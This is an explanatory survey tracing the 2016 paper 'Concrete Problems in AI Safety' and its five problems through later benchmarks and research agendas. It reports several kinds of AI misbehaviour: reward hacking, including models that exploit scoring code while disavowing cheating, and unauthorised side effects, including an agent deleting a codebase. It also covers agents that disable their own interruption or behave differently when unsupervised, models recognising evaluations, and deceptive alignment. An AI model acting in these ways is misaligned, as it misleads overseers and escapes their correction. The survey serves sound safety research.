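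The warehouse problem could still arise in training language models. If an operator stops some of an agent's runs partway through long tasks, and the scoring system marks every unfinished run as a failure, training would favour behaviour that makes a stop less likely, just as interruptions in the rain taught the robot to stay indoors. The natural fix would be to leave the stopped runs out, but if operators mostly step in when a run is going badly, the agent would then train on few runs that went badly.

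## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": accidents and the five research problems

Orseau and Armstrong took the reward function as given and studied one way that training can go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), another joint paper released the same month, describes five ways a machine learning system can do harm its designer never intended and suggests research on each.

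The paper reviews existing research and proposes new work, but contains no theorems or new experiments. It surveys 170 papers, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). Amodei said in an interview, Conn's *Transcript* (2016), that researchers had already written about many of the problems, but in parts of the literature that had little contact with one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), that many of them were not new, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called them minor issues for the systems of the day. The paper mainly contributed a common frame and proposals for experiments on existing systems.

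### What counts as an accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. Because the definition depends on what the designer intended, it separates accidents from several other worries about AI.

Security involves adversaries attacking a legitimate system, such as a criminal trying to fool face recognition software. Abuse, in the paper's sense, involves a criminal who controls the system, for instance by training a program to break into computers. In both cases somebody intends the harm, so neither is an accident. Amodei and colleagues also distinguished accidents from privacy (protecting sensitive data such as medical records), fairness (making sure a system does not discriminate), transparency and economic policy. They supported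 work on all of these and noted that many overlap with accidents.

Accidents and fairness failures overlap considerably. One of Amodei's examples in Conn is Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. Amodei attributed this partly to training data that was largely white faces. Nobody at Google wanted the result, so it was an accident, but it was also a failure of fairness. The paper's categories separate research questions better than they separate incidents.

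Amodei and colleagues then sort accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. If a system would still do harm even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data, the designer gave it the wrong objective function, which is the formula the system is trained to maximise (in reinforcement learning, the reward function). Negative side effects and reward hacking both have this cause.

Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, or could learn it by asking someone, but cannot practically check it often. The system then has to extrapolate from a few checks and may do so badly, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Finally, a system with the right objective can still do harm while it is learning, which is the problem of safe exploration. It can also do harm because it learned from too little data or the wrong kind, which is the problem of distributional shift.

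### Negative side effects

The running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. Suppose it has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will knock over the vase if that saves even a moment. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could still do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out sockets or denting walls.

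Amodei and colleagues had two reasons to hope for a general solution to harmful side effects. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting, so a solution for one task might work for another. People have also usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so an arbitrary change will probably make things worse.

The natural remedy is to charge the robot for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

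r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how much has changed and β sets the price of change. If walking round the vase loses 1 unit of reward and breaking it costs 5 in penalties, the robot walks round. A cooking robot that earns 50 for an omelette will still break the eggs, which a flat ban on irreversible actions would prevent. The hard part is defining d.

The simplest penalty is the distance between the present state and the robot's starting state. Amodei and colleagues call this "very naive", because the robot would resist every change, including those made by other people. Krakovna and colleagues later confirmed the worry in a toy model of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but with this penalty it takes the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore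 a dish that the customer has eaten.

It seems better to compare the robot's future with its future under a passive policy, such as standing still. Changes that would have happened anyway are then not penalized. But standing still is not always passive, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only that the fan is on. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the robot with a policy known to be safe but mediocre, and improving from there.

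Krakovna and colleagues found another fault in the comparison with doing nothing. In another of their toy worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase keeps counting as a change. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

Their own remedy compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and projects both forward to catch delayed effects. It then measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach every possible state, so breaking a hundred vases incurs a larger penalty than breaking one. The remedy avoided the bad behaviour in their small test worlds, but they did not claim it was a complete solution.

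Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to spill it. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and the future state of the world. Loosely, it is how much an observer could learn, in bits, about the agent's actions from their results if the agent acted so as to make them as easy as possible to infer. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and would have more if it were given a key.

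Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, not how much its actions matter. Suppose the robot can press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. There are two possible outcomes, so the button counts as one bit. If the robot can make 16 harmless gestures and somebody writes down which one it makes, that counts as four bits. A penalty on empowerment would therefore be four times as large for the gestures as for the button. The penalty could also give the robot a reason to break the vase now, because that removes the option of breaking it later.

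Another proposal is to leave the robot uncertain about its reward function, with a prior belief that unplanned changes are more often bad than good. This has the same problem as the penalties, because someone still has to decide which state counts as unchanged.

Amodei and colleagues suggested testing whether an agent could learn to avoid vases without being told to, using a simple task such as moving a block among many vases, with a new layout each time. Leike, Martic and colleagues built a similar test at DeepMind in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Their agent has to push a box out of its way, and loses points on a hidden score if it leaves the box where it can't be moved back.

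Side effects are now easy to find outside toy environments. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In many of these cases, the request was ambiguous and the model guessed instead of asking, for example when it was told to forward an email and two emails fitted the description. Without the ambiguous tasks, the figure for successful runs falls to 4.1%. These remaining cases are closer to the vase example in *Concrete Problems*. In one, a model answered a customer's email but also commented on an internal ticket that nobody had mentioned. The test measured whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused damage, so many of them may have been harmless. *OSWorld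 2.0* (2026) describes harmful side effects from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on longer computer tasks, although it checked for them in only some of the tasks.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the agent gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted. If a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more of them. Amodei and colleagues cite a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

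It is tempting to treat every such case as one designer's mistake, with nothing in it for researchers to study. Amodei and colleagues argue that reward hacks have general causes, and list six:

- Partially observed goals: the designer wants a clean office but can only reward what the robot's sensors report, and the robot can affect the report.
- Complicated systems: a more complex agent has more strategies available and more bugs to exploit. A player can in principle run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario.
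- Abstract rewards: a concept like tidiness may need a neural network to judge it, and people already knew how to construct inputs that fool such networks.
- Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop doing so once an agent pursues it. A robot that earns reward for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops: if an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, a brief burst of clicks can make an ad permanently dominant.
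- Environmental embedding: an agent might tamper with whatever computes its reward, as Karnofsky feared. Researchers call this wireheading. If a person gives the reward, the agent may gain by coercing that person.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a feedback loop at OpenAI. To give ChatGPT a nerdy personality, the company trained it with a model that scored its answers. That model gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train newer models, and several versions became fixated on goblins.

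The paper offers ten possible defences and finds weaknesses in most of them. Capping the total reward removes the incentive to seek very large rewards through unlikely exploits, but a robot can still reach the cap by closing its eyes. Combining several reward functions, for instance by using the lowest score, makes cheating harder unless one trick works on all of them, as covering the lens would if every score depended on the same camera.

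A more ambitious idea is to make the reward function an agent that searches for situations that the robot rates highly and a person would rate badly. This agent would have to be more capable than the robot it checks, in a sense that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls "somewhat subtle". Designers could also train the reward function in advance and then freeze it so that the robot cannot influence it, but then nobody can correct it with what they learn later. Or they could plant a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and stop any agent that exploits it, though a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else. The paper also lists Armstrong's indifference as a way to keep an agent from trying to influence its own reward function, provided that the designer can pick out the right variables.

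Amodei and colleagues thought a full solution would be very difficult. They proposed an experiment based on the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions to appear to earn a high reward. They wanted richer environments where such an opportunity arises naturally, and agents that would ignore it. Leike and colleagues made a small version in which an agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for each plant that looks watered. The agent can also put a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered.

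In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models in text versions of DeepMind's test worlds. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini earned an average visible reward of about 13 but scored only 3.4 for the plants it actually watered. This is weak evidence of cheating, because full use of the bucket would have earned about 55, and the models had not been told the task. The goal may also have been unclear in a boat race, where GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one square to collect points. Telling another model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, but a model that reasoned at greater length scored 48 without any instructions.

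The evidence from programming tasks is stronger. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that leading models exploited bugs in the evaluator's scoring code instead of solving the problems. The 2016 paper gives a similar example of an agent that finds a memory bug in its reward function. Amodei had described machine learning systems as literal-minded and short of common sense, but the models METR tested understood that their users did not want them to cheat. They disavowed cheating when asked, but cheated anyway. Understanding the designer's intentions better therefore does not remove the problem, since training still rewards whatever scores well. Rogero concludes that tests that are harder to exploit reduce cheating, but that nobody has found a fix that keeps working as models improve.

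### Scalable oversight

The office's owner might really want a result that would still please them after several hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect every training run for hours, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the owner looks happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals are imperfect objectives, so relying on them can also lead to side effects and reward hacking. In the paper's example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. It could ask about every object, but Amodei pointed out that nobody would buy a robot that did that.

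Amodei and colleagues propose studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes or time steps, but researchers judge it on its performance in all of them. In one version the agent sees its reward in random episodes, and in another it chooses when to ask for its reward.

Suppose the robot cleans the office 1,000 times and the owner inspects 100 of the results. The robot would learn slowly from those 100 alone. The aim is to use the other 900 as well, so that it learns almost as fast as if the owner had inspected every one. The robot might discover that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a full inspection, and then that visible dirt usually predicts the answer. It also has to learn when these predictions fail. If it hides a mess under the rug, the owner looks happy but a full inspection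 goes badly, provided the inspector looks there, so the robot should learn not to hide messes.

The most direct method is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions when the real reward is missing. The predictions are less certain than real rewards, so the agent should give them less weight. A learned reward also brings back one of the dangers listed under reward hacking, that the agent will find inputs the model misjudges. The agent could reduce the uncertainty by asking for the real reward for the most informative events. It could also use the episodes without rewards to learn how the world responds to its actions.

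Amodei and colleagues also discuss distant supervision, in which people give rough information about many decisions at once. In language processing, for example, someone might tell a system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. These methods mostly assume that examples are independent, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and rewards other agents for carrying them out. People would have fewer decisions to judge, but the lower-level agents might pursue their own rewards at the expense of the top-level agent's goals, just as a single agent might pursue its reward at the expense of what people want.

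Their simplest proposed experiment was to give an agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes while it learned to balance a pole on a cart. They expected this to work, and suggested moving on to Atari games, where an agent might request its score only at useful moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up. In December 2016, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* presented a related method, in which an agent that has a reward in only some environments uses its experience there to work out a reward for the others. Leike and colleagues left scalable oversight out of their test worlds because it was hard to express on a small grid. The 2017 paper on human preferences came closer to the original proposal by having people supply occasional judgements.

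### Safe exploration

A learning agent has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways to mop, but not by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket. Common methods explore by acting at random or by assuming that untried actions are good, with no mechanism for avoiding danger. The proofs for safe interruptibility are an extreme case because they require the agent to explore forever.

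Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration might be the most heavily studied of the five problems. Engineers often handle it by writing rules in advance. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly can have an override that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things might go wrong and designers can foresee them, but not for an agent running a power grid.

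More general methods already existed in 2016:

- Risk-sensitive learning optimises the worst case, or penalises variation in the results, instead of maximising the average reward. Nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks.
- An agent can start from expert demonstrations and stay close to them, or do its dangerous learning in a simulator. But demonstrations may not cover everything it needs, and no simulator captures every complex situation.
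- An agent can explore freely inside a region where every mistake is recoverable, as a drone can when it is high above the ground. Someone has to know where that region ends.
- A person can approve risky actions beforehand, but there may be too many of them, or they may come too fast. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly contributed a call to combine these ideas with the new deep learning agents and a proposal for a common test. The test would be a set of toy environments containing many kinds of catastrophe, physical and abstract, that a careful agent could predict. If the dangers were too specific to each environment, agents would memorise them.

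In the version that Leike and colleagues built, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and it must stay out of the water even while learning. All four language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested came close to the maximum score. They already had the kind of general knowledge that the 2016 paper recommended when it noted that buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. But the models had finished training before the test, so their scores do not show whether an agent can learn safely from the start.

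### Distributional shift

A robot trained to clean factory floors may make mistakes in an office, where conditions differ from those in its training. It may use chemicals that are too harsh, or try to wash the office dog with soap. Machine learning systems often perform badly in new conditions, and they can remain confident while doing so. A medical system that is confident but wrong may never refer the case to a doctor. Amodei and colleagues therefore called for systems that usually do well in new conditions and can detect when they are doing badly.

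Statisticians had studied part of this problem for years under the name covariate shift. Let x be an input, such as a description of a dirty floor, and y the correct output, such as the right cleaning product. Write p₀ for the distribution in training and p* for the distribution in use. The covariate shift assumption is that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not:

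p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x)

Engineers can then correct for the change by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose 90% of the training floors are in factories and 10% in offices, and the robot will work where these proportions are reversed. Each office example gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each factory example a weight of 1/9. This works well enough with 100 office examples out of 1,000. With only one, that example gets a weight of 900 and makes up 90% of the total weight, and with none, weighting can't correct for the change.

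The assumption may also be false. If x describes the stain but not the building, the same x requires a harsh product in a factory and a mild one in an office. Without correct answers from the new setting, nobody can check the assumption, so the system may fail without warning.

Amodei and colleagues were more hopeful about methods that assume less, many of them from econometrics, where researchers had long used models that specify only part of how the data arise. One such method tries to estimate a system's error rate in new conditions without correct answers to check against. Suppose two detectors judge whether floors are dirty, and they have the same error rate e and make mistakes independently. They will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree on 18% of floors, and both do better than chance, each must be wrong about 10% of the time. But if both make the same mistakes, they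 will agree when wrong, and the estimate will be too low. Amodei and colleagues were also unsure whether such methods could handle complex tasks.

Developers can also train on many kinds of data and hope that the system will handle a new kind. Even then, the system needs a way to recognize unfamiliar situations and respond sensibly. It could ask a person, if there is time and it can tell what to ask. An agent could also gather more information, for example by moving closer to someone it cannot hear. Amodei and colleagues considered this last option mostly unexplored, and it was one of the places where they went beyond reviewing older work.

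"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recognition system on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech. The system's confidence should match its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure, even if it makes transcription errors. Systems at the time were usually overconfident.

In Leike and colleagues' test, an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, which then moves by one square. The language models Çağatan and Zhao tested did badly, with GPT-5-mini averaging −34 when the maximum is about 40. Çağatan and Zhao traced some of its failures to misjudging its position on the map. Nobody had trained the models on the original bridge, so these results are better evidence of poor map reading than of trouble with a changed environment.

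Rogero describes a medical example that is closer to the kind of accident the 2016 paper was about. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking because the models found a shortcut to a high training score. It is also distributional shift, because the shortcut stopped working at hospitals outside the training data.

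## How far the 2016 list set the field's agenda

Amodei and colleagues hoped that work on their five problems in the systems of 2016 would also help make far more capable systems safe. Later researchers argued about that hope at least as much as about any single problem on the list.

### The argument for starting with present-day systems

The argument makes three claims:

- Researchers can study accidents productively without assuming superintelligence.
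- The faults behind today's accidents are general, and will matter more as AI systems become more capable.
- Experiments on today's systems therefore help against both present and future risks.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of extreme scenarios can become speculative and imprecise, citing two critics of such talk, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence. They expected accidents to matter more because reinforcement learning was improving, agents and their environments were growing more complex, and systems were starting to act on their own instead of only making recommendations. They also thought that small accidents could make the public lose trust in AI, and that case-by-case fixes would no longer be enough for fully autonomous systems.

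The argument also depends on solutions carrying over between systems that share a fault, which the paper mostly takes for granted. A household robot and a power-grid controller might both have a badly chosen reward function, but a penalty that stops the robot from breaking vases may be no use for the grid controller. Whether solutions carry over is an empirical question, and in 2016 nobody had the evidence to answer it.

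Amodei and colleagues used the same argument to set themselves apart from FHI and MIRI, which they placed in a "futurist community" of academics and nonprofits concerned about superintelligence. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own, and wrote that neither institute had focused much on modern machine learning. But they credited Armstrong with an informal version of the side effects problem, and described reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, which MIRI had studied. At least two of the five problems therefore came partly from that community, and their work differed from it mainly in method.

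The "futurists" did not seem to mind. Within days, the Future of Life Institute published Krakovna's *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), which welcomed the paper as a milestone and called its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Krakovna had commented on the paper before it came out, so this is weak evidence of how outsiders received it.

### Problems that weak systems may not have

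One objection is that the most dangerous faults may not appear in weak systems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. Experiments on the weak version would reveal nothing wrong. Amodei and colleagues partly conceded this when they wrote that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward function dangerously. They offered this to explain why so few people had studied the problem, but it is also a reason to doubt that the agents of 2016 were suitable for studying it.

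The best reply is that researchers can give a weak agent the opportunity that a strong one would find for itself. In one of DeepMind's 2017 test worlds, Leike and colleagues included a shortcut to a goal. An agent loses 30 points for taking it if a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of the episodes, and nothing otherwise. Both agents they trained learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. The experiment confirms that training produces agents that behave differently when unsupervised if doing so earns more points. It doesn't show that an agent could work out for itself when it is being watched, because the agents' input included whether the supervisor was there.

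Leading models can now tell, at least some of the time, when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, reports that some models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. When Apollo Research, a safety lab, tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

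This problem did appear in present-day systems once they were capable enough, and researchers are studying it by experiment, as Amodei and colleagues would have wanted. But the critics were right about the timing, since nobody could have run these experiments in 2016. The experiments also depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, which is now in doubt.

### Failures outside the algorithm

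Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute at New York University, thought the list neglected systems already deployed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they matched three of the five problems with real failures.

Raji and Dobbe's examples for safe exploration were two car crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida because it could not tell the lorry's white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board looked beyond the software in both cases. Uber's operator had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on operators although they could have, so the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken over but relied too much on the car. Raji and Dobbe call this ability to take over safe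 interruptibility, although Orseau and Armstrong's property is about what an agent learns from interruptions, not whether anyone interrupts it in time. This mistake does not weaken their argument, because a theorem about learning does not help a driver who has stopped paying attention.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" used IBM's Watson as its example for scalable oversight. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on Watson over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from training on patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

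Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with a lawsuit against Netflix over private viewing records exposed through a competition to improve its recommendations. They argue that companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it, whereas the 2016 paper assumes a well-meaning designer. They also point to harms that occur before a system acts, such as badly paid work labelling disturbing images.

In the list's defence, Amodei and colleagues had limited it to accidents. If Netflix knowingly risked its subscribers' privacy, the result was not an accident in their sense. Uber's software did fail to identify a pedestrian outside a crossing, and a car that could detect that a situation was unfamiliar might have slowed down. Three chosen problems and a few cases cannot establish how often institutions are more to blame than algorithms.

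Even so, Raji and Dobbe's main complaint has held up well. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. A list of research problems for engineers cannot provide those incentives.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

The clearest early sign that researchers took up the 2016 list is *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which Leike and colleagues released in November 2017. It contains nine test worlds covering eight safety problems. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten cells and has two scores. The agent sees the reward function, while a hidden "performance function" measures what the designers want. A world poses a robustness problem if the two functions are the same, as in the lava lake, and a specification problem if they differ, as in the tomato garden.

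Leike and colleagues suggested that specification problems should probably come first. Their reason was that an agent earns more reward by overcoming a robustness problem, so training already pushes it in the right direction, but nothing pushes it to correct a faulty reward function.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that is off-policy like Q-learning, and A2C, which is on-policy like Sarsa. They trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents exploited the tomato garden and the boat race, and both pushed the box where they could not move it back. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither algorithm is designed to pursue a score it cannot see, so these results are better read as demonstrations of expected problems. Both agents also did poorly on robustness. When the bridge was moved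 by one cell, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava. Both learned to cross the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

The off-switch test put Orseau and Armstrong's theory into practice. An agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. One cell in the corridor stops it half the time, and it then loses points until the episode ends, which can take 100 steps. A button disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a short detour. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored it, as the theory predicts for an off-policy agent, but only after a small change to its code. When the interruption replaced the agent's choice of "left" with "up", the program had to record "up" as the action taken. This is Orseau and Armstrong's condition that the interruption should look like the agent's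 own action.

Off-policy learning, which makes an algorithm ignore interruptions, also makes it ignore its own impairments, as another gridworld shows. The agent can collect gold worth 50 points, or first drink some whisky for 5 extra points, after which it moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drinks the whisky because off-policy learning estimates the value of the best policy as if the agent could follow it, and the best policy after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it learned from the random moves and left the whisky alone.

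The 2016 list was one of several influences on "AI Safety Gridworlds". Four of the paper's eight problems match the list: side effects, reward hacking (here called "reward gaming"), safe exploration and distributional shift. But the paper cites "Concrete Problems" as the source for side effects only. It traces safe exploration to a 2014 survey, distributional shift to a 2009 book, and reward gaming to a blog post that Amodei wrote with Jack Clark. Outside institutes also contributed directly. Researchers at MIRI helped develop the absent supervisor environment, and FHI's Toby Ord suggested the one that became the tomato garden.

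### Safety Gym

Two years later, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) took up safe exploration on its own. It has three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty, and a robot incurs a cost whenever it runs into clutter. In the accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem. The agent looks for a policy π that solves

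maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R is the expected reward, C is the expected cost and d is the limit the designer sets.

To see why this differs from subtracting a fine for each collision, suppose a self-driving taxi earns 10 per trip. In an hour, it makes three trips and has one collision if it drives recklessly, or makes two trips and has none if it drives carefully. Reckless driving earns 30 minus the fine, compared with 20 for careful driving, so any fine below 10 leads to reckless driving. If fares double, the fine has to exceed 20. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the taxi meets that rate.

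In OpenAI's tests, methods that adjust the penalty in this way worked better than a more elaborate algorithm called Constrained Policy Optimization, contrary to an earlier result. The hardest tasks may have been too difficult for all of these methods. An agent that collides too often while finding the right penalty has not explored safely, so Ray and colleagues reported the average cost over all of training as well as the cost at the end.

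Safety Gym clearly continues the 2016 agenda, but Amodei co-wrote both, so it is poor evidence that the list persuaded anyone new. Citations by other researchers are more independent evidence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a "landmark" and goes through its five problems, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites both the list and Raji and Dobbe's critique. The paper had become a standard reference, though people can cite a list without letting it decide what they work on.

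### Goals that nobody specified

The 2016 paper covers whether the designer chose the right objective and whether the system learned well enough to achieve it. Its most important omission came to light in 2019, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what happens if training produces a system with an objective of its own.

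Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network weights that score well. The network it finds may be one too, for instance if it plans ahead by comparing the results of different actions. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below". They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people, some of whom decide not to have children.

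"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the designer wants, and inner alignment means making sure that the network's own objective matches the training objective. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training can't favor one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective will navigate competently to a red object instead of the door.

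The 2016 paper's category of distributional shift partly covers this problem, since the failure appears when conditions change. But most of its examples involve a system that misjudges its situation, like the robot that washes the office dog. The agent in the maze may judge its situation correctly, and better perception would only take it to the red object faster. Hubinger and colleagues also describe "deceptive alignment", in which a network understands the training objective but pursues it only as a means to a different end. Its behaviour in training would look perfect, so this is a more exact version of the worry about a treacherous turn.

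MIRI, which Amodei and colleagues had considered too philosophical, supported the research and so helped to identify a problem that their own approach had missed, probably because the problem was hard to see in the agents of 2016. The 2019 paper's weakness, by contrast, was that its argument was conceptual, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood.

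### The revision of 2021

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 list, helped to revise it five years later in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). They and their co-authors call the paper "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", which makes it the list's clearest direct successor. The paper sorts the problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

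In the 2021 paper, robustness includes deliberate attacks as well as unfamiliar conditions. Alignment covers side effects and reward hacking, renamed "proxy gaming". It also includes a warning that a system may pursue a different objective from the one its designers wrote down, which is close to Hubinger and colleagues' concern. Systemic safety covers the setting in which people use AI, with proposals for machine learning tools to defend against cyberattacks and improve official forecasts. This is somewhat closer to Raji and Dobbe's position, but the remedies are still technical. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the 2016 paper concentrated on alignment and robustness, while the 2021 paper widened "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects.

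Monitoring is the biggest addition, and it was largely a response to large language models. Larger versions of GPT-3 had learned to do arithmetic without explicit training in it. If abilities can appear without warning, researchers cannot assume that they know how a model can fail. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted developers to scan models for hidden abilities, and warned that a capable agent might learn to behave differently under observation, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. They thus conceded a good deal to critics of working with weak systems, but still proposed experimenting on the latest models.

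### The agendas of 2025 and 2026

Lists of open problems are now common, and not all of them derive from the 2016 paper. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on how neural networks compute their answers. Its authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and more than a dozen other organisations, and Apollo compiled their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Like the 2016 paper, the survey covers open problems, existing methods and suggested next steps, but its subject is one that Amodei and colleagues had set aside under "transparency". Olah, who shared first authorship of the 2016 paper, did some of the early work that Sharkey and colleagues build on, so the two agendas are connected more through him than through the 2016 list.

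*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It lists over a dozen sources for its proposals, including agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI safety institute. The list omits "Concrete Problems" but includes work by Hendrycks, so the 2016 paper may have had some indirect influence.

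The 2026 edition followed a second meeting in May, with participants from 13 countries. Six researchers, four of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, chose the problems in 2016. The 2026 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as government institutes, universities and charities. Wider participation does not make the choice of problems neutral, because the process was designed to find points of broad agreement and the text highlights topics on which competitors lose little by cooperating. It may therefore underrate problems that companies would prefer to keep to themselves.

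The 2026 Singapore Consensus divides technical work into specifying what a system should do, building it, verifying it and controlling it in use. This division is closer to the research priorities that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark attached to the 2015 open letter than to the five problems on the 2016 list, and Russell and Tegmark sit on the Consensus's steering committee. Even so, the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since both documents borrow from ordinary safety engineering.

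The five problems have fared differently in the later lists:

| Problem in 2016 | Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One test world | "Unintended consequences" | Shares a heading with reward hacking |
| Reward hacking | Two test worlds | "Proxy gaming" | A leading concern in testing |
| Scalable oversight | Left out | No heading | Has its own heading |
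| Safe exploration | One test world | No heading | No heading |
| Distributional shift | One test world | Part of robustness | Part of robustness |

Of the problems on the 2016 list, reward hacking has lasted best, and the term still means much the same thing. Side effects have a lower profile as a research problem, although real incidents now occur. The Consensus mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. It recommends restricting what agents can access, a more modest aim than teaching them to avoid damage in general.

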